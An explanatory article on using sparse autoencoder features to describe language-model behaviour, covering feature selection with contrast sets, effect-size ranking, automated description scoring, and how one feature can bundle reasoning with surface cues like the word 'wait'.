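# Describing model behaviour with sparse autoencoder features, and why one feature can bundle unrelated patterns

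## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what describing behaviour with one requires

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It reconstructs that activity from a few active units out of a large set, often tens of thousands and sometimes millions. Each unit is called a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge or errors in computer code, which makes them attractive for describing what a model is doing or what a round of training has taught it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying its inner workings.

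A feature's name can mislead. For example, a feature might fire both on passages where a model works through a problem step by step and on the word "wait". Models trained to reason at length write "wait" a lot, often when they go back to check something. If the feature is more active after a training run, the model could be reasoning or correcting itself more, or it could only have picked up a habit of writing "wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word as an example: a feature that mainly detects "wait" can separate reasoning text from other text very well without representing any reflection or backtracking.

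*Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" in a reasoning trace by whether it comes before or after the point where the model's probability for its answer jumps. The word tends to open a new line of thought before the jump and to introduce a double-check after it. The word and the behaviour therefore tend to occur together, and what we can say about the model depends on exactly what the feature is, how it affects the model, and which model it came from.

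### Tokens, activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. This vector may hold 512 numbers in a small model and holds thousands in large ones. Sparse autoencoders commonly take the residual stream as input, which is a running total for each token that every layer adds to.

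A single neuron, which is one number in one of these vectors, usually has no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one coherent concept is called monosemantic.

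The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and store far more concepts than it has neurons. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with one another, so this works well only if few concepts are present at any moment. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it picks up a little of every direction that points partly along that axis.

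Superposition may not be the only reason neurons mix patterns. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it and still got neurons that mixed patterns, and they explain why with a small calculation. In it, one on-off neuron has to help predict what follows four equally common patterns, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on a single pattern, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two of the patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes patterns.

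### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE looks for the concept directions that the neurons obscure. Write x for an activation. The SAE has an encoder, which turns x into a long list f of feature values, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature owns one row of E, which decides when it fires, and one column of D, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

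‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without a penalty like this, an SAE with more features than x has dimensions could copy its input, and its units would have no particular meaning.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 version, shown above, penalises the total size of the active values, which also shrinks features that should be strongly active. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. The JumpReLU version, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature its own threshold, sets any value below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size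 of their values.

An SAE's training loss contains no term for meaning, behaviour or the model's next word. The SAE learns whichever features help it reconstruct activations with few features active at once. Bricken and colleagues concede that features could in principle reflect structure in the training text that the model doesn't use, so they tested what their features do. The reconstruction is also incomplete, and any account of behaviour built on the features omits what they fail to capture. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

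### When a feature fires and what it writes

People tend to name a feature after the text that activates it, but that describes only what the encoder detects. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a feature that fires on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mostly hurt the model's prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's". Their SAE used the same direction for detecting and for writing, yet what activated the feature still differed from what it helped predict, because the model's later layers use the presence of an apostrophe to predict that an "s" comes next.

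What activates a feature can differ greatly from what the feature makes the model write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features from Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. Both use the words that a feature's decoder direction most favours when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear among those words. The output score measures how far amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" scored 0.82 for input and almost zero for output, and when the researchers amplified it hard, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 scored zero for input and 0.81 for output, and amplifying it at a suitable strength made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

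Timing matters here too. A model writes one token at a time, so a feature that fires on "wait" fires once the word is already on the page, and whatever led the model to write it acted one token earlier. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, took this seriously. They cut reasoning traces off just before "wait" and estimated how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability that the word would come next. (Their features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that decomposes the activations of two models jointly, in this case a reasoning model and the base model behind it.)

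### The founding papers and feature splitting

Dictionary learning, the technique of expressing data as sparse combinations of learned directions, is decades old. Interest in applying it to language models grew quickly in the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues, and a few weeks later Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that SAE features were more interpretable than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

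A feature for Arabic script illustrates both the accuracy and the limits of these early examples. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose to 98% among its strong activations and fell to 25% among the faintest. The feature also missed some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired instead. This resembles what researchers now call absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one that should have fired.

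In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer, and found features for people, countries, code errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. They also saw feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower features as the dictionary grows. A San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Coverage was still incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

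How finely an SAE divides patterns into features depends partly on its dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. In the "wait" example, a small SAE might have one feature for reasoning text, which a larger SAE might split into several, perhaps for double-checking, restarting and the word "wait" itself. The single feature in the small SAE would then be poor evidence that the model treats these as one thing.

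### Reading a model and reading a text

All of this work studies a model using an SAE trained on that model's own activations. An SAE can also describe text, whether a person or another model wrote it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run text through a "reader" model and tag it with the SAE features that activate. With Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, they compared answers from Grok-4 with those from nine other models, which required no access to Grok-4's weights. They found that Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguities in a question.

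In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to play the board game Diplomacy and tagged the transcripts of its training games with features from a Gemma model.

If the "wait" feature belongs to the model under study, its firing is evidence about that model's internal state, whereas the firing of a reader model's feature is evidence about the text as the reader encodes it. A Gemma feature that fires on a Qwen transcript may show that Qwen's writing has changed, but it doesn't directly show how Qwen arrived at that change. Surface regularities, the low-level patterns of words, punctuation and stock phrases, are sometimes less of a concern when the features come from a reader. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find linguistic cues that a machine wrote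 a passage, and a characteristic phrase is one such cue.

### Three standards for a handle on behaviour

Bricken and colleagues asked for more than a pattern one can name. A decomposition is useful, on their account, if people can interpret what makes each feature fire, if its downstream effects fit that interpretation, and if the features together account for much of what the layer does. Someone describing a behaviour can turn this into three standards for a feature:

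- It *predicts* the behaviour if its firing, on text that played no part in choosing it, indicates whether the behaviour is present.
- It *explains* the behaviour if it takes part in the computation that produces it, in the role its description gives it.
- It *changes* the behaviour if turning it up or down makes the model do more or less of the thing itself, and not just of its outward signs.

Features often meet one of these requirements but not the others. Yan and colleagues grouped several features under the description "self-correcting mid-thought", with "Wait—" as the typical sign. They then asked other language models to judge which of two game excerpts came later in training. Giving the judges the description improved their accuracy by 53%, though one excerpt in each pair came from text where the features had fired, which presumably made the task easier. The description therefore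 helped with prediction, but it doesn't explain why Qwen began to write this way, and the features could hardly explain that because they belong to Gemma.

Explanation can come apart from conspicuous firing. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence to finish: the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, runs through Los Angeles and California. When they switched off features one at a time, those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers basketball team mattered most. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of firing and the California feature 97th, and of the ten most active features just three were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. Anyone who had described the model's thinking from its loudest features would have missed most of it. (The researchers themselves call the example somewhat cherry-picked.)

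When Troitskii and colleagues amplified the features that most promoted "wait", many of them soon made the model produce strings like "WaitWait...". Pushing the same features in the opposite direction made the word disappear. Their best guess is that these features contribute to the word itself, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger any particular kind of reasoning. Amplifying some of the features that suppressed "wait" had broader effects, making the model return to its initial approach, express uncertainty, or wrap up and answer. These examples come from a single prompt, so they illustrate a difference but don't show how common it is.

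Successful steering is weaker evidence than it seems about what a feature normally does. Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that this kind of steering usually takes a feature to levels it would not normally reach. For example, Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge after Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value. The feature's effect at that level may differ from its effect at normal levels.

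### Bundling in features and in descriptions

Bundling means joining unrelated patterns in one feature or one description. Typically it joins task-relevant content, which belongs to the behaviour under study, with surface regularities. Patterns are "unrelated" here if each can occur without the other, even if they often occur together. For example, the word "wait" and reasoning go together in a model's transcripts, but people also wait for buses, and a proof can proceed without the word.

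| Text | Detector of "wait" | Reasoning feature | Bundled feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that contains "wait" | fires | fires | fires |
| Reasoning without "wait" | silent | fires | fires |
| "Wait" in a note about a bus | fires | silent | fires |

On ordinary reasoning transcripts, which mostly resemble the top row, the three look much the same.

A feature can fire weakly or strongly, and it may mean different things at different strengths. Cunningham and colleagues report one whose machine-written description was the number 5, with moderate to low activity on personal names and some nouns. Someone who read only the strongest examples would call it a feature for the number 5.

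A description can also cover more or less than its feature does. In an early method of automated interpretation, a language model describes a feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the feature fires. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every use of "stop" got a high score under this method. A description can also leave something out. If the "wait" feature really is bundled and its label reads "step-by-step reasoning", the label omits half of what activates the feature, and every rise in its activity will look like a rise in reasoning. Rewriting the label fixes both errors, but it can't separate patterns that the feature itself combines.

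Whether a bundled feature is worth keeping depends on the claim it is meant to support. Ma and colleagues call a feature a "genuine reasoning feature" only if it fires reliably on reasoning, does not fire on other text that contains the same stock phrases, and responds the same way when someone rewords the reasoning. A feature that bundles reasoning with a stock phrase fails the second condition, however well it tracks reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning. An accurate label for such a feature might be "step-by-step reasoning, and the word 'wait' in any setting", and a claim that the model had learned to reason more would need evidence from passages without the word.

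## Selecting the features that change with a behaviour

Only a few of an SAE's features relate to a given behaviour. To find them, researchers usually gather a contrast set, which consists of one collection of text that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and look for features that are more active on the first. This procedure picks up every difference between the two collections, including those unrelated to the behaviour, so the results depend heavily on which texts go into each.

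### From text to one number per feature

Ma and colleagues built their contrast sets from public data. For reasoning texts, they used s1K-1.1, which holds 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed reasoning traces, and a broader set of 6,000 questions with written-out reasoning. For comparison, they used the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them into 64-token pieces. In their main experiments, on Google's Gemma 3 models, an SAE with 16,384 features converted each token's activation into feature values. This gave about a million values per piece, most of them zero.

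To rank the features, researchers need one number per feature for each text. They have several ways to get it:

- The maximum is the feature's strongest value anywhere in the text. It favours features that fire rarely but strongly, as many word detectors do, and a text with one "wait" can score as high as a text with ten.
- The mean favours features that fire on many tokens, such as one for a language or a formal style. It dilutes features that fire on only one or two.
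- The sum rises with repetition and also with the length of the text.
- A yes-or-no value records only whether the feature fired. A faint activation on something irrelevant then counts as much as a strong one.
- The value at the last token reflects the whole text, because a model that reads from left to right has seen everything by then. It would miss a detector for "wait" unless the text happened to end there.

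Ma and colleagues chose the maximum, partly to make the result less sensitive to length, but a longer text still gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature has a 1% chance of firing on any token, it has a 47% chance of firing at least once in 64 tokens and a 99% chance in 500. Comparing long reasoning traces with short direct answers could therefore make many irrelevant features look relevant. Cutting all the texts to the same length avoids this.

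No way of summarising activations is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which used raw activations rather than SAE features, got its best results from the last token for environmental content and from the maximum across tokens for social and governance content. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), yes-or-no values for the full set of features gave better classifiers than the model's hidden states or plain word counts, but keeping only the strongest 20 or 50 features per token sometimes worked even better.

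### Cohen's d and a detector for "wait"

Ma and colleagues rank features mainly by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within each group:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the feature's average values on the two collections, s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

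Suppose a feature only detects the word "wait". Its value is 1 for texts that contain the word and 0 for all others. The word appears in 60% of the reasoning texts and 15% of the rest, so the feature's averages are 0.60 and 0.15. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is its average, so the variances are 0.24 and 0.1275. If the collections are equally large, s² is the average of these, about 0.184. Then s is about 0.429, and d is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.429, or about 1.05.

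That is as high as the best average d Ma and colleagues found for their candidate reasoning features. They took the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and the average d per set ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in their main experiments. Three further models gave averages between 0.602 and 1.015. A feature that only detects words would score high enough to be in these sets, so we can't tell from a high d whether a feature responds to a behaviour or to its vocabulary. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the selected features as hypotheses and test them by inserting words into unrelated text and by rewording the reasoning.

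Ma and colleagues offer two alternative ways to rank features. One is the AUC, the chance that a feature scores higher on a random reasoning text than on a random other text. The other is the ratio of how often the feature fires on each collection. The table applies all three measures to the word detector and two other made-up features. The first fires on 30% of reasoning texts and nothing else. The second combines both patterns, firing on "wait" and also on 30% of reasoning texts, whether or not they contain the word. Ties count as half in the AUC, and the frequency ratio adds 0.01 to both frequencies, as they do, to avoid dividing by zero.

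| Feature | Fires on reasoning | Fires on other text | Cohen's d | AUC | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of "wait" | 60% | 15% | 1.05 | 0.725 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning only, often silent | 30% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.650 | 31 |
| Bundled | 72% | 15% | 1.41 | 0.785 | 4.6 |

Cohen's d and the AUC both rank the bundled feature first and the clean one last, because both scores rise when a feature fires on more of the reasoning texts. The frequency ratio ranks the clean feature first by a wide margin. On the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the three rankings, the lists overlapped substantially, so the choice mattered less than this difference suggests. But some of the overlap arose because they included only features with an AUC of at least 0.6. A feature that fired on 15% of reasoning texts and never on anything else would have an AUC of 0.575 and be excluded.

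A feature can also pass a significance test by chance. Among 16,384 features unrelated to reasoning, about 160 would pass at the 1% level. Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, and checking the selected features on fresh texts also helps rule out chance results.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gives examples of features with a high d in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. For one contrast between topics, the top feature had a d of 0.60, and the words it most promoted included "midfield", "winger" and "Trafford". These words fit football, a topic people recognise largely by its vocabulary. The third feature had a d of 0.57, but it mostly promoted fragments with no obvious theme, such as "anooga" and "ickets".

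### When the wording is what one wants to find

Someone analysing a dataset may find it useful to learn that a stock phrase distinguishes one part of it from the rest. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are especially good at this kind of discovery, though they may be less effective for acting on known concepts.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts from texts that each have an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, and proposes statements about what predicts the outcome. The SAE works on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, so there are no tokens to combine. To select features, the method fits a regression that minimises

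(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

where N is the number of texts, y holds the outcomes, Z holds the feature values and β gives each feature a weight. The penalty on the right forces most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust λ until the desired number of features is left. A language model then describes each one.

Cohen's d scores each feature separately, whereas this regression fits them all together and tends to drop any that add little information beyond the others, so the resulting list is more varied. This can be a problem when studying reasoning, because the regression may drop a true reasoning feature if a "wait" detector predicts the outcome slightly better.

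The method selects features but reports descriptions, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. They define a feature's separation as the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts where it fires and texts where it doesn't. A description's separation can be lower than its feature's by at most

δ = (1 − r) / q

where r is the smaller of two rates: how often the feature fires when the described concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature fires. The denominator q is the share of texts without the concept or the share without the feature, whichever is smaller, and it is usually close to 1. Take a feature with a separation of 0.15. If q is 0.95 and r is 0.9, the description is sure to have a separation of at least 0.045, but once r falls below about 0.86 the bound guarantees nothing. Descriptions therefore need checking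 on their own account.

Movva and colleagues did this by having a language model mark which held-out texts fitted each description, and then testing whether these marks predicted the outcome. They used headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches from the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. Of the 60, 45 were statistically significant. The three baselines managed 24, 23 and 20:

- NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units.
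- BERTopic groups texts by topic.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost $69.92 and took 15 hours. BERTopic cost only $0.19. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses came close to restating the rating, such as one about disappointment with the overall dining experience.

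The headline data came from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article. The patterns found were in wording, which a headline writer can change. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer.

Jiang and colleagues use a simpler ranking for comparing models. They reduce each feature's maximum activation in a response to yes or no, then subtract the highest frequency of yes among the comparison models from the frequency in the target model. They write new descriptions for the top 200 features, have a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses, and have another check every response for each hypothesis. In the Grok-4 comparison, clarifying ambiguities was 20 percentage points more common and inviting further interaction was 46 points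 more common. The baselines, in which a language model read pairs of responses and proposed differences directly, cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

They also rank pairs of features by correlation, which is high when two features appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They discard pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet". In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX notation in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the response. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", that a formatting instruction had put into the synthetic training data. A language model that searched the same data missed the correlation. Tulu had learned the phrase and unexpectedly used it even in some coding answers, particularly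 when the problem had several parts and a named character.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind built detectors of AI-written text from each feature's maximum activation at four layers of a Gemma 2 model. They discarded features whose descriptions predicted their activity poorly and fitted the same kind of penalised regression to the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for text like the training data and for two collections that differ from it. The SAE row is the version that adapts existing SAEs to the detection texts but leaves the language model unchanged.

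| Detector | Similar to training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural network | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Grammar and style counts (gram2vec) | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Binoculars, used off the shelf | 73.1 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| SAE features with accurate descriptions | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The neural network does best on text like its training data, but the SAE detector does better on other text. On a separate collection of academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, apparently because some features are much more common in human reviews and others in AI-written ones. One feature fires on double colons after bold section headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Another fires on "seem" or "seems" used to give an opinion, which occurred in about 60,000 human reviews and 1,133 AI-written ones.

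Whether such cues are legitimate depends on the detector's purpose. The paper argues that a formatting habit is fair evidence if AI-written text shows it across many contexts, but acknowledges that other researchers recommend removing formatting features. Another version used the SAEs without adapting them. Its most influential features are harder to defend because many responded to HTML attributes and software licences, which may reflect where the human and AI texts came from more than who wrote them.

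### Ranking without a contrast set

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, use features to choose training examples for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Using only the instruction data, they score each feature by multiplying its average activation by the length of its decoder direction, then dividing by the entropy of its non-zero activations. The score therefore favours features that are common, strong and steady, which could easily include a detector for a punctuation mark.

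The same four features ranked highest for two different instruction datasets. On Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, three of them had the labels "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and the fourth had no label. Only "numbers after quotes" had activation records, so Swift and Psounis couldn't check what the other three respond to. That feature fired on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which doesn't fit its label very well.

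Features can evidently still help to choose training data when nobody knows what they mean. Swift and Psounis trained a Qwen model on 100 of the selected examples, and it scored 20.5 on a mix of instruction-following and benchmark performance. Training on 100 random examples gave 18.6, and training on the full dataset gave 18.9. Two rival selection methods did better, at 21.7 and 22.6.

The top ten features were also the same for both datasets, which Swift and Psounis take as a hint that some features are generally associated with instruction-following. But apostrophes and quotation marks are common in most English text, and that alone could explain the overlap. Ranking the features on ordinary web text as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

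### Matching the two collections

In a better contrast set, the two collections are as similar as possible apart from the behaviour. Length is the easiest thing to match. To match topic, researchers can compare answers to the same prompts, as Jiang and colleagues did, or headlines for the same article. Mathematics problems and general web text differ in subject and notation as well as in reasoning, so a feature for equations could rank highly. Answers to the same prompts can still differ in format, because one model may use more bullet points than another, so researchers may also need to strip out the formatting or ask for a fixed layout.

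Controlling for vocabulary takes more work. In the "wait" example, a researcher could add texts that use the word but contain no reasoning, until it appears in 60% of the texts in each collection. The word detector's d then falls from 1.05 to zero, and the bundled feature's d falls from 1.41 to 0.26. The clean reasoning feature ranks first because its d stays at 0.93.

When suitable texts are scarce, statistical control can partly substitute for them. Movva and colleagues tested whether their hypotheses still predicted party when the regression also included counts of 300 phrases that earlier research had linked to Republican or Democratic speakers in Congress. Of 33 significant hypotheses, 28 did. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) applies this control during feature selection, using a regression that accounts for variables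 the researcher names, such as topic or period. This can also identify a feature that rises with the behaviour in one topic and falls with it in another, even though the two effects might cancel out in the pooled data.

Both approaches deal only with the cues a researcher has thought of. Balancing "wait" does not control for "hmm" or "let me check", and it can introduce new differences. If the added texts come mostly from travel forums, for example, features for buses and airports will now distinguish the collections. Some wording is also hard to separate from the behaviour. Writers who go back to check a step usually signal it somehow, so a collection without such signals would contain an unrepresentative sample of checking.

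Matching also doesn't split a bundled feature. The one in the example still fires on 72% of the reasoning texts and 60% of the others. With 1,000 texts on each side, that difference is statistically significant even after correcting for the 16,384 features tested. A researcher who accepts any significant difference would keep the feature, although most of the reasoning texts that activate it do so because they contain "wait".

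## Writing a feature's description and scoring it

After selecting a feature, researchers need to describe what it responds to. A person can do this by reading the texts that activate the feature, but not for all of an SAE's 16,384 features, so researchers mostly use language models. One model, the explainer, writes a description, and another, the scorer, tests it by using the description to predict when the feature fires.

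### From example texts to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description of what these had in common, such as "math expressions". They then built a test set of 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that didn't. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to predict whether each text would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

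The choice of examples affects both the description and its score. If a bundled feature fires strongly on "wait" and more weakly on other reasoning, its 15 top texts may all contain "wait", and the explainer gets no examples of the other pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by taking five examples from each quarter of the feature's activation range. Cunningham and colleagues got significantly lower scores when they tested descriptions only on random fragments instead of on a mixture of random and top-activating ones, although their SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

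Scorers can be asked for different predictions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three kinds of score:

- In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023, and it is expensive to run.
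- In *detection*, the scorer reads whole texts and picks out those that contain activating tokens.
- In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activated the feature.

Differences between detection and fuzzing scores can be informative. Suppose a "wait" detector has the description "step-by-step reasoning". Most texts that activate it may well contain reasoning, so the description does well in detection. It does worse in fuzzing because it doesn't indicate that the mark belongs on "wait" rather than on the equation beside it. Kim and colleagues interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign that the explainer has found the general context but missed a pattern in the tokens.

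### What a high score can hide

A high-scoring description separates activating texts from the other texts in the test set, but it can still leave out part of what the feature responds to. Suppose 40 of the bundled "wait" feature's 50 activating test texts contain reasoning and the other ten are about waiting for buses. The description "step-by-step reasoning" gets the 40 right and the ten wrong. If none of the 50 random texts contains reasoning, it gets all of those right too and scores 0.90, which is also the average that Korznikov and colleagues report for a normally trained SAE.

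*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. In such a sample, the correct prediction is always "does not fire", so a description that names only Socrates looks perfect, as would an unrelated description such as "soup recipes".

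Test sets in which half the texts activate the feature, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, greatly reduce this problem. If the activating texts are split evenly between the two triggers, the "Socrates" description scores 0.75. But if only one in ten activating texts is about Los Angeles, it scores 0.95, so a less common second pattern can still go unnoticed.

The opposite problem is that a feature that fires almost everywhere leaves hardly any negative examples to test its description on. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 that is described as being about climate change but fires on nearly 97% of tokens.

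Predicting how strongly a feature fires is sensitive to extreme values. A common version of this test divides the range from zero to the feature's maximum into ten equal bins, so one extreme value can push all the others into the lowest bin. Ronge and colleagues list features that can respond orders of magnitude more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to ordinary words.

### Ranking low, medium and high activations

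Zhang and Wang's remedy is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). They sort each feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation relative to that feature's own distribution. In each test question, the scorer sees one example from each group, without the activation values, and has to rank the three using only the description. Only the correct order counts, which guessing would achieve one time in six. Each question includes a high-activation example, so the description "Socrates" will fail whenever that example is about Los Angeles.

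The method was tested on 80 synthetic features, each given a correct description and one with the medium and high cases swapped. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Scoring with binned strengths did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

The "dominance" in the name concerns how to average over features. Most evaluations count every feature equally, but a few features account for much of an SAE's activity. A feature's dominance on one input is its share of the total activation:

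ρᵢ = |fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

Zhang and Wang averaged this over inputs, divided the features into four equal groups by dominance, and sampled from each group. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. The scorer got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

A gap of 2.3 percentage points is small. In terms of Cohen's d it is 0.28, well below a medium effect, and about a third of the SAEs showed no deficit at all. It did persist when Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they fire, and when they changed the explainer and the scorer. It also varies a lot with the type of SAE:

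| Type of SAE | How it enforces sparsity | Dominant quarter compared with the rest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens | −5.9 |
| TopK | keeps the k largest values for each token | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | trains nested dictionaries of increasing size | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | changes the form of the penalty during training | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | penalises total activation | −1.1 |
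| JumpReLU | gives each feature a threshold | +1.1 |
| Gated | decides separately whether and how strongly to fire | +1.7 |

The JumpReLU and Gated SAEs do not show this deficit, and their small differences in the other direction are not significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that this may only reflect their default settings, which left many features active at once in these two types.

Zhang and Wang interpret the lower scores of dominant features as a sign that these features are less monosemantic. A low score could also mean that the explainer described a coherent feature badly, but a further experiment supports their interpretation. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, and without a language model as judge, dominant features were again less likely to respond to only one concept. Dominant features were also more redundant in the main experiments, partly because of what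 Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, where features that fire in different contexts write almost the same direction. For someone who relies on descriptions, the overall level of the scores may matter more than the gap between dominant and less dominant features, since the scorer got the order wrong more than a third of the time even for the less dominant ones.

### Coffee, coffins and five similar labels

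Ronge and colleagues compared feature descriptions with feature behaviour in Llama 3.1, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature in layer 29 is described as "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". They suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words like "casket" instead, so the feature's effect on the output also followed the letters.

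Two other features had similar problems. One described as being about Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Another, described as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires on a camera's exposure setting. Random test texts would rarely reveal such mistakes, because few of them contain the relevant words.

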